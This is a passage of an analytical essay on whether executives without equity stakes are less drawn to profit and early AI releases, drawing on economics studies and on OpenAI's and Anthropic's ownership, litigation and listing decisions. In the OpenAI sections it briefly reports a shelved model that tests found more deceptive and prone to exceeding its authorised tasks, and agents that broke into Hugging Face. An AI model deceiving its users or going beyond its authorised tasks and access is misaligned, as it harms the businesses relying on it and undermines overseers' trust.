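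The size of this incentive depends on two numbers. Let μ be the weight that employers give to their earlier opinion of the manager, which leaves 1 − μ for the latest result, and let δ be what a dollar of next year's pay is worth to the manager today. If talent drifts over time, so that employers never stop learning about it, an extra dollar of results this year adds to later pay an amount worth:

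δ(1 − μ) / (1 − δμ)

When employers give old and new evidence equal weight and δ is 0.9, this comes to 82 cents, so a manager who owns nothing has nearly the incentive of a sole owner. The figure is far too high for a real chief executive, because the model assumes that employers compete until they pay out everything they expect a manager to produce. If talent never changes, the incentive also fades with experience. If the first year's result makes up half of employers' estimate of the manager, then after nine years each year's result makes up only a tenth, so an established executive has less to gain from a good year than a newcomer. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected mathematical errors in this part of the paper, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

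Employers in Holmström's model expect the extra effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. A manager who eased off would still look less talented, and Holmström compares the situation to a rat race. The head of an AI company may be in a similar position if investors expect a new AI model every few months, since they would give little credit for a launch on schedule but see a late one as a sign of weakness.

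Holmström also warned more broadly that what improves a manager's reputation may have little to do with what improves the company's finances. A spectacular launch can improve an executive's reputation even if it loses money. Career concerns can also make an executive timid, because a public failure is evidence of poor judgement. Holmström noted that companies often find their younger managers too unwilling to take risks. Under this theory, an executive without a stake has a reason to care how a launch looks, but that concern could lead to either an early or a late launch.

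Private benefits of control are a second reason to work without a stake. Investors care about the financial return, while a founder may also value carrying out their own strategy or answering to nobody. Barton Hamilton found that self-employed people earned less than employees, both initially and later, and suggested that they accept this to be their own boss. Wasserman (2017) notes in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* that self-employed people under-report their income, but that a smaller gap remains after adjusting for this.

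These benefits last only as long as the job, so an executive without shares may pursue growth simply to satisfy directors and investors who own them.

The third motive is the mission. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model agents who value a project's success for its own sake, such as doctors committed to saving lives. The chance of success depends on the agent's effort, which the principal cannot observe. Effort rises with the sum of the bonus for success and the agent's own motivation, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If the agent has no attractive offer elsewhere, the principal does best to pay a bonus of half the difference between the value of success to the principal and its value to the agent, or no bonus if the agent values success at least as much.

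Suppose success is worth $40 million to the principal, and that each $1 million of bonus or motivation adds one percentage point to the chance of success:

| Worth of success to the agent | Best bonus | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $20 million | 20% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 30% |
| $40 million | nothing | 40% |

In this model, the agent with no bonus works hardest. An executive without a stake may therefore be the most driven person in the industry, and a board that finds such a person has little need to offer shares. Whether outsiders should welcome that depends on the mission, which in the model is anything about a project that makes people value its success beyond the money. Building a powerful AI system before anyone else would qualify, as would building a safe one.

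Besley and Ghatak put more weight on choosing the right agent than on designing the right bonus, because agents are less motivated when they don't share the organisation's mission. They also warn that an organisation whose members agree about its mission is hard to change. If the staff of an AI company all believed that the world needed their model soon, they might resist a slower schedule even if none of them owned shares.

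### What executives do for an honour

A knighthood or damehood is a good test of status as a motive because it brings no salary. New Zealand stopped awarding them in April 2000 and brought them back in March 2009. Konrad Raff and Linus Siming used both changes to study the country's biggest companies. Foreign chief executives could not receive these titles, so the companies they ran served as a comparison group.

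After the titles were abolished, employment fell by 21% relative to the comparison group, while profit margins and productivity rose, according to *sacrifice corporate profits* (2016), an article from NHH, Raff's business school. Bianchi reports in *The Weird Effects of Knightood* that the pattern reversed when the titles returned, and that the changes were clearest in industries with weak competition. Executives who hoped for a title seem to have kept more staff than their shareholders would have liked.

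The reversal makes the study more convincing, since another explanation would have to account for opposite changes in 2000 and 2009. But New Zealand has few large companies, and those that hire foreign executives may respond differently to a boom or a recession. A fall of 21% is also surprisingly large for the loss of a title that most of these executives would never have received. One business leader called the idea of putting profits second nonsense, then added that he attended to "the overall interest of the company", a phrase that Raff said can mean almost anything.

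Siming found similar effects in Sweden and Germany. Sweden stopped awarding state orders of merit in 1974, and pay then rose by 7.1% for chief executives of listed companies who had not yet received one. Shareholders apparently had to make up for the lost honour with money, so the rise gives a rough idea of what the honour had been worth. Siming (2016), in *Government Awards as Economic Instruments of Governance*, examined six German states that introduced orders of merit at different times after reunification. Profitability fell and employment rose after each introduction, although the executives who won the awards did not run less profitable companies than the others.

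French evidence suggests the opposite. Belot and Waxin (2025), in *Government awards to CEOs*, studied chief executives appointed to the Legion of Honour. The winners' companies had higher valuations than similar companies, and their share prices rose when the awards became public. Boards were also more likely to dismiss winners for poor performance. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Belot and Waxin measured what followed an award, including better access to politicians, while Raff and Siming measured what executives did in the hope of one. A government may also prefer to honour people whose companies are already doing well.

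These studies show that executives respond to more than money, but offer little evidence that seeking status always favours profit. Executives who wanted a politician's approval kept people in work, because politicians like employers who do. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2009) compared chief executives who won awards from the business press with similar executives who did not, and found that the winners' companies went on to perform worse. The winners spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. *The Superstar CEO Curse*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how they also managed their companies' reported earnings more often as they won more awards.

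The awards may not have caused all of this. Malmendier and Tate concede that a quality such as charisma could both attract journalists and make an executive's results more erratic. Malmendier adds, with some irony, that magazines might be good at picking people who are about to underperform.

Fame can also strengthen the effect of a stake. Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, measured American companies' air pollution from 2005 to 2022 by the cost of the damage it did. After a chief executive won a prestigious award, the company's pollution was about 14% higher than that of matched companies, and the difference lasted for up to five years. The difference was larger where equity made up more of the executive's pay. Higher pollution was also associated with better financial results, so executives with more equity had more to gain from polluting.

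Bouwman and Indriawan explain the increase by moral licensing, the tendency of people who feel they have earned moral credit to allow themselves worse behaviour. That explanation is a little strained, because the awards were for business success, not good deeds. Another possible explanation is that award winners face less opposition. Bouwman and Indriawan cite a finding by David and colleagues that shareholders, especially mutual funds, side with management more often once the chief executive has won such an award. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to treat the effects of status and equity as independent, because an award may give an executive more freedom and a large stake may give them a reason to use that freedom for profit.

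### Stars and small sums

All of these studies rely on honours that governments or magazines chose to give. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014), in *No margin, no mission?*, instead assigned rewards at random, though to people very unlike chief executives. A public health organisation in Lusaka, Zambia, recruited hairdressers and barbers to explain HIV prevention to their customers and sell them female condoms. The researchers divided 1,222 stylists by neighbourhood into four groups, and 771 of them completed the training and learned what reward they could earn. One group received no reward, one earned a 10% margin on each sale, and one earned a 90% margin. The fourth received a thermometer-shaped display, which the organisation stamped with a star for every sale.

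From a year of sales, Ashraf and colleagues estimated how many condoms the stylists would have sold if all of them had received the same offer:

| Reward | Estimated sales |
|---|---|
| None | 10,686 |
| 10% margin | 11,938 |
| 90% margin | 12,504 |
| Stars | 22,496 |

The display might have worked as an advertisement, so the researchers gave some stylists in the other groups an identical-looking thermometer whose stars showed average sales in the area. This version had no effect on sales. The original stars worked better where more neighbouring salons were collecting them, which suggests stylists cared about how they compared with their peers.

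However, the stars were compared with a small financial reward. A stylist on the 90% margin who sold nine packs, about the average, would have earned roughly 4,000 kwacha in the year, a tenth of the fee for attending the training. Money did raise sales among the poorest stylists, for whom such sums mattered more. An equity stake in a frontier AI company can be worth billions, so the experiment cannot show that fame would outweigh it. It is still consistent with the earlier argument that money motivates people somewhat less when they already have plenty, and that other rewards then matter more. Ashraf and colleagues also cite Ian Larkin's work on a software company, where employees gave up about $27,000 of revenue to earn a gold star and company-wide recognition.

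The experiment also tested whether rewards undermine people's commitment to a cause. Before the programme began, each stylist could donate part of a 12,500 kwacha payment to a charity for AIDS patients. Those who gave more than the median responded more strongly to both kinds of reward. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, the stars were more than twice as effective for stylists who cared about the cause. An executive's sincere belief in a mission therefore does not protect against the wish for recognition. The two motives worked together in the experiment, which was beneficial because the stars rewarded something useful. Rankings of AI models are also public, but they mostly reward capability, and it is hard to rank companies by the accidents they have avoided.

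### What founders pay to stay in charge

Wasserman used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-sciences start-ups between 2005 and 2012 to examine whether companies were worth less when founders kept control. He scored each company from 0 to 2, giving one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Each additional point was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower at the most recent funding round. The gap was widest among companies at least three years old.

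*The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) describes a choice between being "rich" and being "king", which arises because a growing company needs money and experienced people, who want a say in return. Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and within two years had given investors three of its five board seats. When the company next needed money, the board replaced him with a more experienced manager, who later sold it for $375 million. Cirne accepted that he could not have achieved this himself, but regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he paid the bills himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board, even though this meant the company's value rose more slowly.

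A lower company valuation doesn't always make the founder poorer, because founders who raise less outside money usually keep more of the shares. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million if its founder gave up both kinds of control, and 20% less for each kind the founder kept. Keeping both would leave it worth $64 million. A founder who owned 40% either way would lose $14.4 million by keeping control. But a founder who owned 60% of the less valuable company would have $38.4 million instead of $40 million, a loss of only $1.6 million.

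The direction of cause is also uncertain. A founder may keep control because no good investor wanted to buy in. Wasserman reduced this problem by tracking changes within companies that answered the survey in several years. This removes lasting differences between companies, but not the effect of a recent decline in one company's prospects. Only 10% to 20% of the companies he invited took part each year. The study is good evidence that control and value often conflict, but weaker evidence of how much money founders knowingly sacrifice.

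Founders of frontier AI companies may not have to choose between wealth and control. Wasserman expected founders who contribute more themselves to keep more control, and investors eager to buy into a leading AI company may accept terms they would refuse elsewhere. Such founders can have both, which makes it hard to tell which they care about.

Salary is an equally poor guide to an executive's motives. Some chief executives take a salary of one dollar. Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang called this a ruse, since equity awards often made up for the missing salary, while other researchers have taken it more seriously as a sign of commitment. An executive who gives up $1 million a year and holds $500 million of shares recovers the money when the share price rises by 0.2%. Giving up the salary therefore doesn't show how an executive with neither a salary nor a stake would behave.

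### Votes without matching ownership

Founders often keep control after a listing through dual-class stock, which gives their shares more votes than those sold to the public. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. With twenty votes a share, 4.8% is enough. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) examined the rules of American companies with several share classes and found that most would let a controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and a sizeable minority with less than 5%. They argue that the danger to other shareholders grows as the controller's stake shrinks. A controller with 4.8% of the equity bears less than five cents of every dollar the company wastes, and the other shareholders cannot vote the controller out.

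Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found signs of such waste in American dual-class companies. Where insiders' votes exceeded their economic ownership by more, chief executives received higher pay, acquisitions hurt shareholders more often, and capital spending added less to shareholder value. Companies weren't randomly assigned these gaps, and a founder who intends to spend freely has more reason to insist on extra votes. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from people who enjoy running something large and bear little of the cost.

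Companies with more than one class of stock have not obviously done worse on the stock market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Technology companies that have listed with several classes since 1980 did about 19 percentage points better than comparable stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. In 2025, 41% of American listings had more than one class, including 15 of the 31 technology listings, compared with about 10% of American listings over the previous 45 years.

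Ritter's figures and the study of waste can both be right. Only founders of very promising companies can persuade investors to give up their votes, so the dual-class group probably starts with better businesses. Investors who expect some waste also pay less for the shares, so they can earn a good return even if the waste occurs. Three years may also be too short a period, because founders tend to sell their shares gradually, which widens the gap between their votes and their ownership. These returns also exclude harm to people outside the company.

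In the extreme case, an executive with control but no stake may approve a profitable launch for the fame alone, as in the earlier example, or even a launch that loses money. Suppose launching a model before it is ready would bring the executive fame they value at $20 million, but would drive away customers and cost the company $2 billion. An executive with no shares would approve the launch, while one who owns 1.4% of the company would wait, because launching would cost them $28 million. In this example, any stake above 1% is enough to prevent the launch.

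A stake can restrain other kinds of ambition in the same way. An executive who wants to run the world's largest AI company may buy more computing power than the business can use, but one who owns shares bears part of the loss. This protects outsiders only when the ambitious choice is also bad for the company. When that choice is profitable, an executive without a stake is freer to be cautious.

How well an executive without a stake uses that freedom depends partly on whose admiration they want. A government that preferred slower releases could honour executives who postpone them, and the New Zealand study suggests that some might respond. But titles had the most effect in industries with weak competition. An AI executive who delayed a launch to earn an honour could lose customers to a rival, whereas competition would not deter one who wanted to be famous for launching first.

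## OpenAI, whose chief executive holds no direct stake

Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 without directly owning any of its shares. The fifth premise of the critics' claim is that an executive without a stake is not drawn toward profit and early release, and no other frontier developer is a better test of this premise. One company is a small sample, and Altman differs from other chief executives in other ways too. But OpenAI has had to choose between money and caution several times, and its leaders had to testify about their own finances at a trial in 2026.

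### Who was allowed a stake

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon found that it needed billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and that only directors without one could vote where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's founders therefore largely shared its later critics' concern that financial stakes could influence decisions. But the voting rule applied only to directors' votes, so an executive with a large holding could still decide from day to day what to build and how soon to finish it.

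The company also capped returns. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap changes incentives mainly when a holding is near the limit. An investor whose $10 million had grown to $950 million could gain only another $50 million but could lose the full $950 million, and so would have reason to be cautious. In 2019 investors were too far from a hundredfold return for the cap to make them cautious.

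Altman sat on the board, and owning no equity allowed him to vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. He told the *All-In* podcast in 2024 that he originally took no equity because the board needed directors without a financial interest. By that account, he gave up a claim on profits but kept a vote, so his lack of equity is weak evidence that he cared little about influence.

Asked by a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 how much he earned, Sam Altman said that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in it. "I'm doing this because I love it," he added, as Fox News reported. His salary was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). His Senate answer did not cover his investments in other companies.

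In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman 7% of the company as part of a restructuring. The stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Altman told staff that reports of a giant stake were untrue. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company but had not discussed a figure. No grant followed. A 7% stake, if not diluted by later share sales, would have been worth nearly $60 billion by May 2026.

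OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. It removed the caps and gave ordinary shares to investors and staff, but none to Altman. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and took a 26% stake then worth about $130 billion. By May 2026 OpenAI valued the stake at about $200 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. At that valuation, a 1% rise in the company's value adds about $2 billion to the foundation's stake. The foundation must spend the money on its charitable purposes, but it now has a large financial interest in the company whose mission it is responsible for protecting.

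The attorneys general of California and Delaware required that a safety committee be able to halt the release of a model, and that the company's directors put the mission first in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, welcomed this but regretted that the directors' duty does not explicitly cover other decisions in which commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. A release date is both a commercial and a safety decision, so whether the duty applies to it depends largely on how the directors classify it.

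The board can still dismiss Altman, as its predecessor did in November 2023. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) called this extremely unlikely because he had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board than before. At the time of the restructuring, outside directors Taylor and Adam D'Angelo also had financial ties to OpenAI, since each ran a business that bought from it or stood to gain from its growth.

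### Altman's account in 2026

In an interview published by *Vanity Fair* in October 2026, Altman confirmed that he holds no direct equity, Dina reports. He described "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. He called his decision not to take stock a mistake, saying that most people do not think about the world that way and that having no equity had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing".

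Critics of equity stakes would expect the opposite effect. Altman seems to mean that people who see someone turn down a fortune look for a hidden reason. He said money had once motivated him strongly but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. This fits the earlier argument that another billion means less to someone who already has several.

When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to true". He called the job the most interesting and most impactful in the world, and spoke of wanting to leave a mark. Economists would class all of these as private benefits of control, which in the earlier invented example were enough to make an executive with no shares approve a dangerous launch. Altman's answer suggests that he has a motive of this kind. It doesn't show how strong the motive is or which way it pushes him, since a person can hope to be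 remembered for building the first very powerful system or for having held one back. He was also speaking for publication, as the head of a company that hopes to sell shares to the public.

In the same interview, he promised that after a listing the mission would come before the share price. If the price fell, he said, "Then it falls." The promise is more believable from him than from someone with $10 billion in the stock, because he would lose almost nothing directly. But he needs staff and investors, who would lose a great deal.

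### Investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman is rich because of what he owns elsewhere. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, took the company to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and his lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. They were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, as Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports. *Forbes* estimated his whole fortune at $4 billion. These are the main entries:

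| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.65 billion, about a third of the company | Agreements on future electricity |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Partnership |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion of computing |
| Reddit (social media) | None; he had sold a stake once worth over $600 million | $200 million data deal |

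The size of a deal is a poor measure of the conflict of interest it creates. The Cerebras contract is enormous, but even if Altman's holding there had grown tenfold, the gain would have been under 1% of his fortune. His ties to Helion matter far more. He chaired its board from 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro.

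Helion has no revenue and, like every other fusion company, has yet to show it can produce commercially viable power. A promise from a large customer can therefore change what investors will pay for a stake in it. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed a first agreement in 2024. According to the House Oversight Committee (2026), which cites press reports, he later proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. The deal would have raised the paper value of his own holding from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. That gain of about $9 billion would have roughly equaled the value of a 1% stake in OpenAI at the time.

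OpenAI declined to invest. It took rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, which Helion has used to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In June Helion (2026) announced a funding round that valued it at $15.5 billion, nearly three times its previous valuation. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that also draws on the *Journal*, values Altman's stake after the round at $4.1 billion at least. OpenAI's interest may explain part of the increase, but investors were also backing other companies that promised electricity for data centres.

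Altman's defence is that he recused himself from decisions in which he had a personal interest. Under cross-examination, he said his recusal in the Helion case covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reports. He did not sign the 2024 agreement, and he left Helion's board in March 2026 while the companies explored a larger agreement. He did take part in the negotiations with Reddit. He testified that the board had asked him to because he knew the background best, that other people were in the room, and that the board would approve any final terms.

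This narrow recusal removes Altman's vote on a contract but not his part in suggesting the supplier, and colleagues know whose investment they are judging. The House committee cites a report that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion proposal because they worried that their comments might end up in court. Recusal also has no effect on broader strategy. Altman said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and computing power, and until March he did this while chairing an energy company. Any decision to build more data centres raises demand for electricity, even if someone else signs the contracts.

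Altman's outside holdings give him a different incentive from the one critics of equity stakes describe. A shareholder in OpenAI gains when the company earns more than it spends, while a shareholder in one of its suppliers gains when OpenAI spends more, even if it overpays. Neither gain requires an early release, and the supplier's is less closely tied to one. Suppose a successful launch raised OpenAI's value by 1% and Helion's by 0.2%. A 1% owner of OpenAI would gain about $85 million, while Altman's $4.1 billion stake in Helion would gain $8 million. His outside investments give him a strong reason to favour particular deals and rapid expansion, but only a weak reason to release a given model in March instead of June.

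In May 2026 ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine these dealings before OpenAI goes public, and the House committee asked for documents on how the company handles conflicts of interest. The list from the trial may be incomplete, since the *Journal* identified more than 80 companies in which Altman has invested, at least ten of which had dealings with OpenAI or were discussing them.

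### Brockman's $30 billion

Unlike Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, holds a direct stake in the company. He testified that it was worth almost $30 billion, or about 3.5% of a company then valued at $852 billion. Each 1% change in OpenAI's value changes the value of his stake by about $300 million.

Musk's lawyers emphasized a journal that Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were deciding whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote that September. In the same entry, quoted in *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". A few weeks later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions", though he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit company without a nasty fight.

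On the stand, Brockman presented the money as secondary to the mission. He said the founders had already recognised that they needed a for-profit company to support OpenAI's work, and he was asking himself which of several paths he would be happy to get out of bed for. He said that with a billion dollars he would have felt "good" and stopped caring about the difference. Musk's lawyer asked several times why, in that case, he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit, and the judge remarked that Brockman had not really answered.

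The journal is unusually good evidence of motive because Brockman did not write it for an audience. It shows that money was on his mind when he helped choose OpenAI's structure. But the same entry also mentions control, and both were reasons to reject Musk's terms, so it doesn't establish which was decisive. It also provides no evidence about release dates, since OpenAI had little to sell in 2017.

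Comparing Altman with Brockman may be more useful. They helped found OpenAI and have run it together for years, but Brockman has a fortune in its shares and Altman has none. They took the same side in 2017, and both led the company when it restructured in 2025. If equity were the main influence, Altman would probably have resisted the commercial turn more than Brockman did, and there is little public sign of that. However, they may not have judged independently. The House committee notes that Brockman owns part of Altman's family fund and shares in two start-ups that Altman has backed.

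### Staff with shares

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its rules still allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors testified at the trial about a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". The directors apparently distrusted him partly because they knew little about his investments.

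Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and he returned. Many of them had money at risk. Investors were preparing to buy employees' holdings at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

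This is the clearest case of the process that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes, in which staff with a large interest in future profits override a structure designed to restrain them. But employees also had reasons to sign the letter other than equity. The board gave them almost no explanation, many of them admired Altman, and refusing to sign when nearly everyone around you signs is uncomfortable even for someone with no shares. Microsoft's offer of jobs also reduced the threat to their income. More than nine in ten employees signed, but it is impossible to tell from the letter how many would have done so without equity.

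Whatever the motives, Altman and his directors learned from the episode that the company could collapse if its staff turned against the leadership. Altman therefore has reason to protect the value of employees' shares even if he owns none himself. Employees are also much richer than they were in 2023. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion.

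### What the Musk trial decided

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and asked the court to remove both from their posts. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit for suing was three years, according to Fortune (2026).

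The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) points out, so they never decided what Altman and Brockman had done or why. The ruling is therefore not evidence of whether they put the mission first. Musk said he would appeal, but even a judgement on the merits would mainly concern whether OpenAI had broken binding commitments to a donor, and people can break or keep commitments out of either conviction or self-interest.

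The documents and testimony are more informative than the verdict, but they need careful reading because lawyers for a direct competitor chose which of them to show the jury.

### Testing before release

OpenAI appears to have shortened its safety testing even though its chief executive holds no direct stake. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside testers had only days to check the company's newest models for dangerous abilities, and that some had less than a week for a model called o3. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

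OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That may be partly true, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that took people weeks. The answer is less convincing for dangers that testers find only after experimenting with a model for a long time.

The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month, and the new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It was also raising up to $40 billion from investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank, and part of the money depended on OpenAI changing its structure. These pressures give a company reason to keep launching products whoever owns its shares. That OpenAI shortened testing under a chief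 executive with no direct stake is good evidence that a company can rush without its chief executive having one. It doesn't show whether Altman would have moved even faster with 7% of the company.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. If Murati is right, an executive with no shares to sell was willing to skip a safety step. However, she now runs a competing company, and her account does not establish his motive.

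### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

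Someone who accepts the fifth premise could cite this decision as an example of the freedom a leader has without shares, but a sensible shareholder might have wanted it too. Companies pay OpenAI for agents that work on their files and accounts with little supervision, and they would not keep paying for one that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself.

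Public pressure had also been building. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and in early September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Another embarrassing release that autumn would have been damaging, but holding the model back may have done OpenAI fairly little harm, because it released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It is also unclear how much of the decision was Altman's.

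The case is still evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned launch on safety grounds. A stronger test would be whether it held back a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

### The listing that did not happen in 2026

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, a week after Anthropic and four days before Musk's SpaceX began trading (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). On 11 September Altman ruled out a listing that year. In an interview, he said concerns about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He argued that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest, and said it had discussed pausing development when models reach new levels of capability. According to Fortune's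 *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), his position is that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

The timing casts some doubt on the safety explanation. *The New York Times* had reported on 25 June, eleven weeks before the interview, that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay until 2027. A main consideration was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then quickly fallen. Markets were also unsettled as renewed war with Iran pushed up the price of oil. Altman may have come to believe the safety argument over the summer, but the company was already considering the same decision for ordinary financial reasons.

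Revenue is another possible reason. OpenAI's draft papers disclosed some $665 billion of commitments to buy chips, energy and data-centre capacity, according to the Wallstreetcn article, which cites *The Information*. A listed company has to publish its accounts every quarter, and public investors would ask at once how sales could grow fast enough to cover those commitments. Altman told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI was prepared to grow revenue more slowly than it could, which is easier without a share price that reacts to quarterly results.

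In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether an apocalyptic future is easier to talk about than present concerns. She connects the timing of Altman's remarks to the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation, and notes that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and are still waiting to cash out.

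Altman did have less to lose from the delay than his colleagues. Brockman has a stake worth almost $30 billion that he cannot easily sell, while Altman has no shares to sell. The fifth premise may hold in this respect, since a chief executive without a stake has less to gain from an early listing and can more comfortably postpone one. Private share sales also make waiting easier for the staff, as does investors' willingness to fund OpenAI at an $852 billion valuation without a listing.

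Staying private does not slow product releases either. OpenAI launched its next flagship model two months after ruling out a listing on safety grounds. When Altman spoke in September of slowing down, he mostly meant a joint slowdown by the leading companies, ideally with governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who does own shares in his company, called for a slower pace the following day.

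## Anthropic, whose founders hold small stakes and most of the votes

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he owned about 240 million Anthropic shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the price the company set for its listing two months later. In *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculated from the October prospectus that the other six co-founders each held between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company.

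Amodei, the chief executive, has the sixth largest stake of the seven founders. Chris Olah, who leads research into what happens inside AI models, holds slightly more. Scholl proposed that AI companies pay cash to the people who judge a model's risks, but Olah, one of Anthropic's most senior safety researchers, has as much money tied to the share price as Amodei.

### What the stake is worth

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they first traded publicly at $111.50 on 19 November. The listing slightly reduced each founder's stake. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, and the company issued 1.1 billion new shares to the public and another 313 million to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Lichtenberg's estimate implies about 16.9 billion shares before the listing, counting options and other rights to shares. The new shares bring the total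 to about 18.4 billion.

| Amodei's stake | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 240.6 million | 237.3 million |
| Part of the company | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Worth at $83 | $20.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Worth at $111.50 | $26.8 billion | $26.5 billion |
| Gain from a 1% rise from $83 | $200 million | $197 million |
| Gain from a 1% rise from $111.50 | $268 million | $265 million |

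Some reports list higher percentages for founders because they leave out options and other rights to future shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the number of existing shares at 13.4 billion, which would make Amodei's stake about 1.8%.

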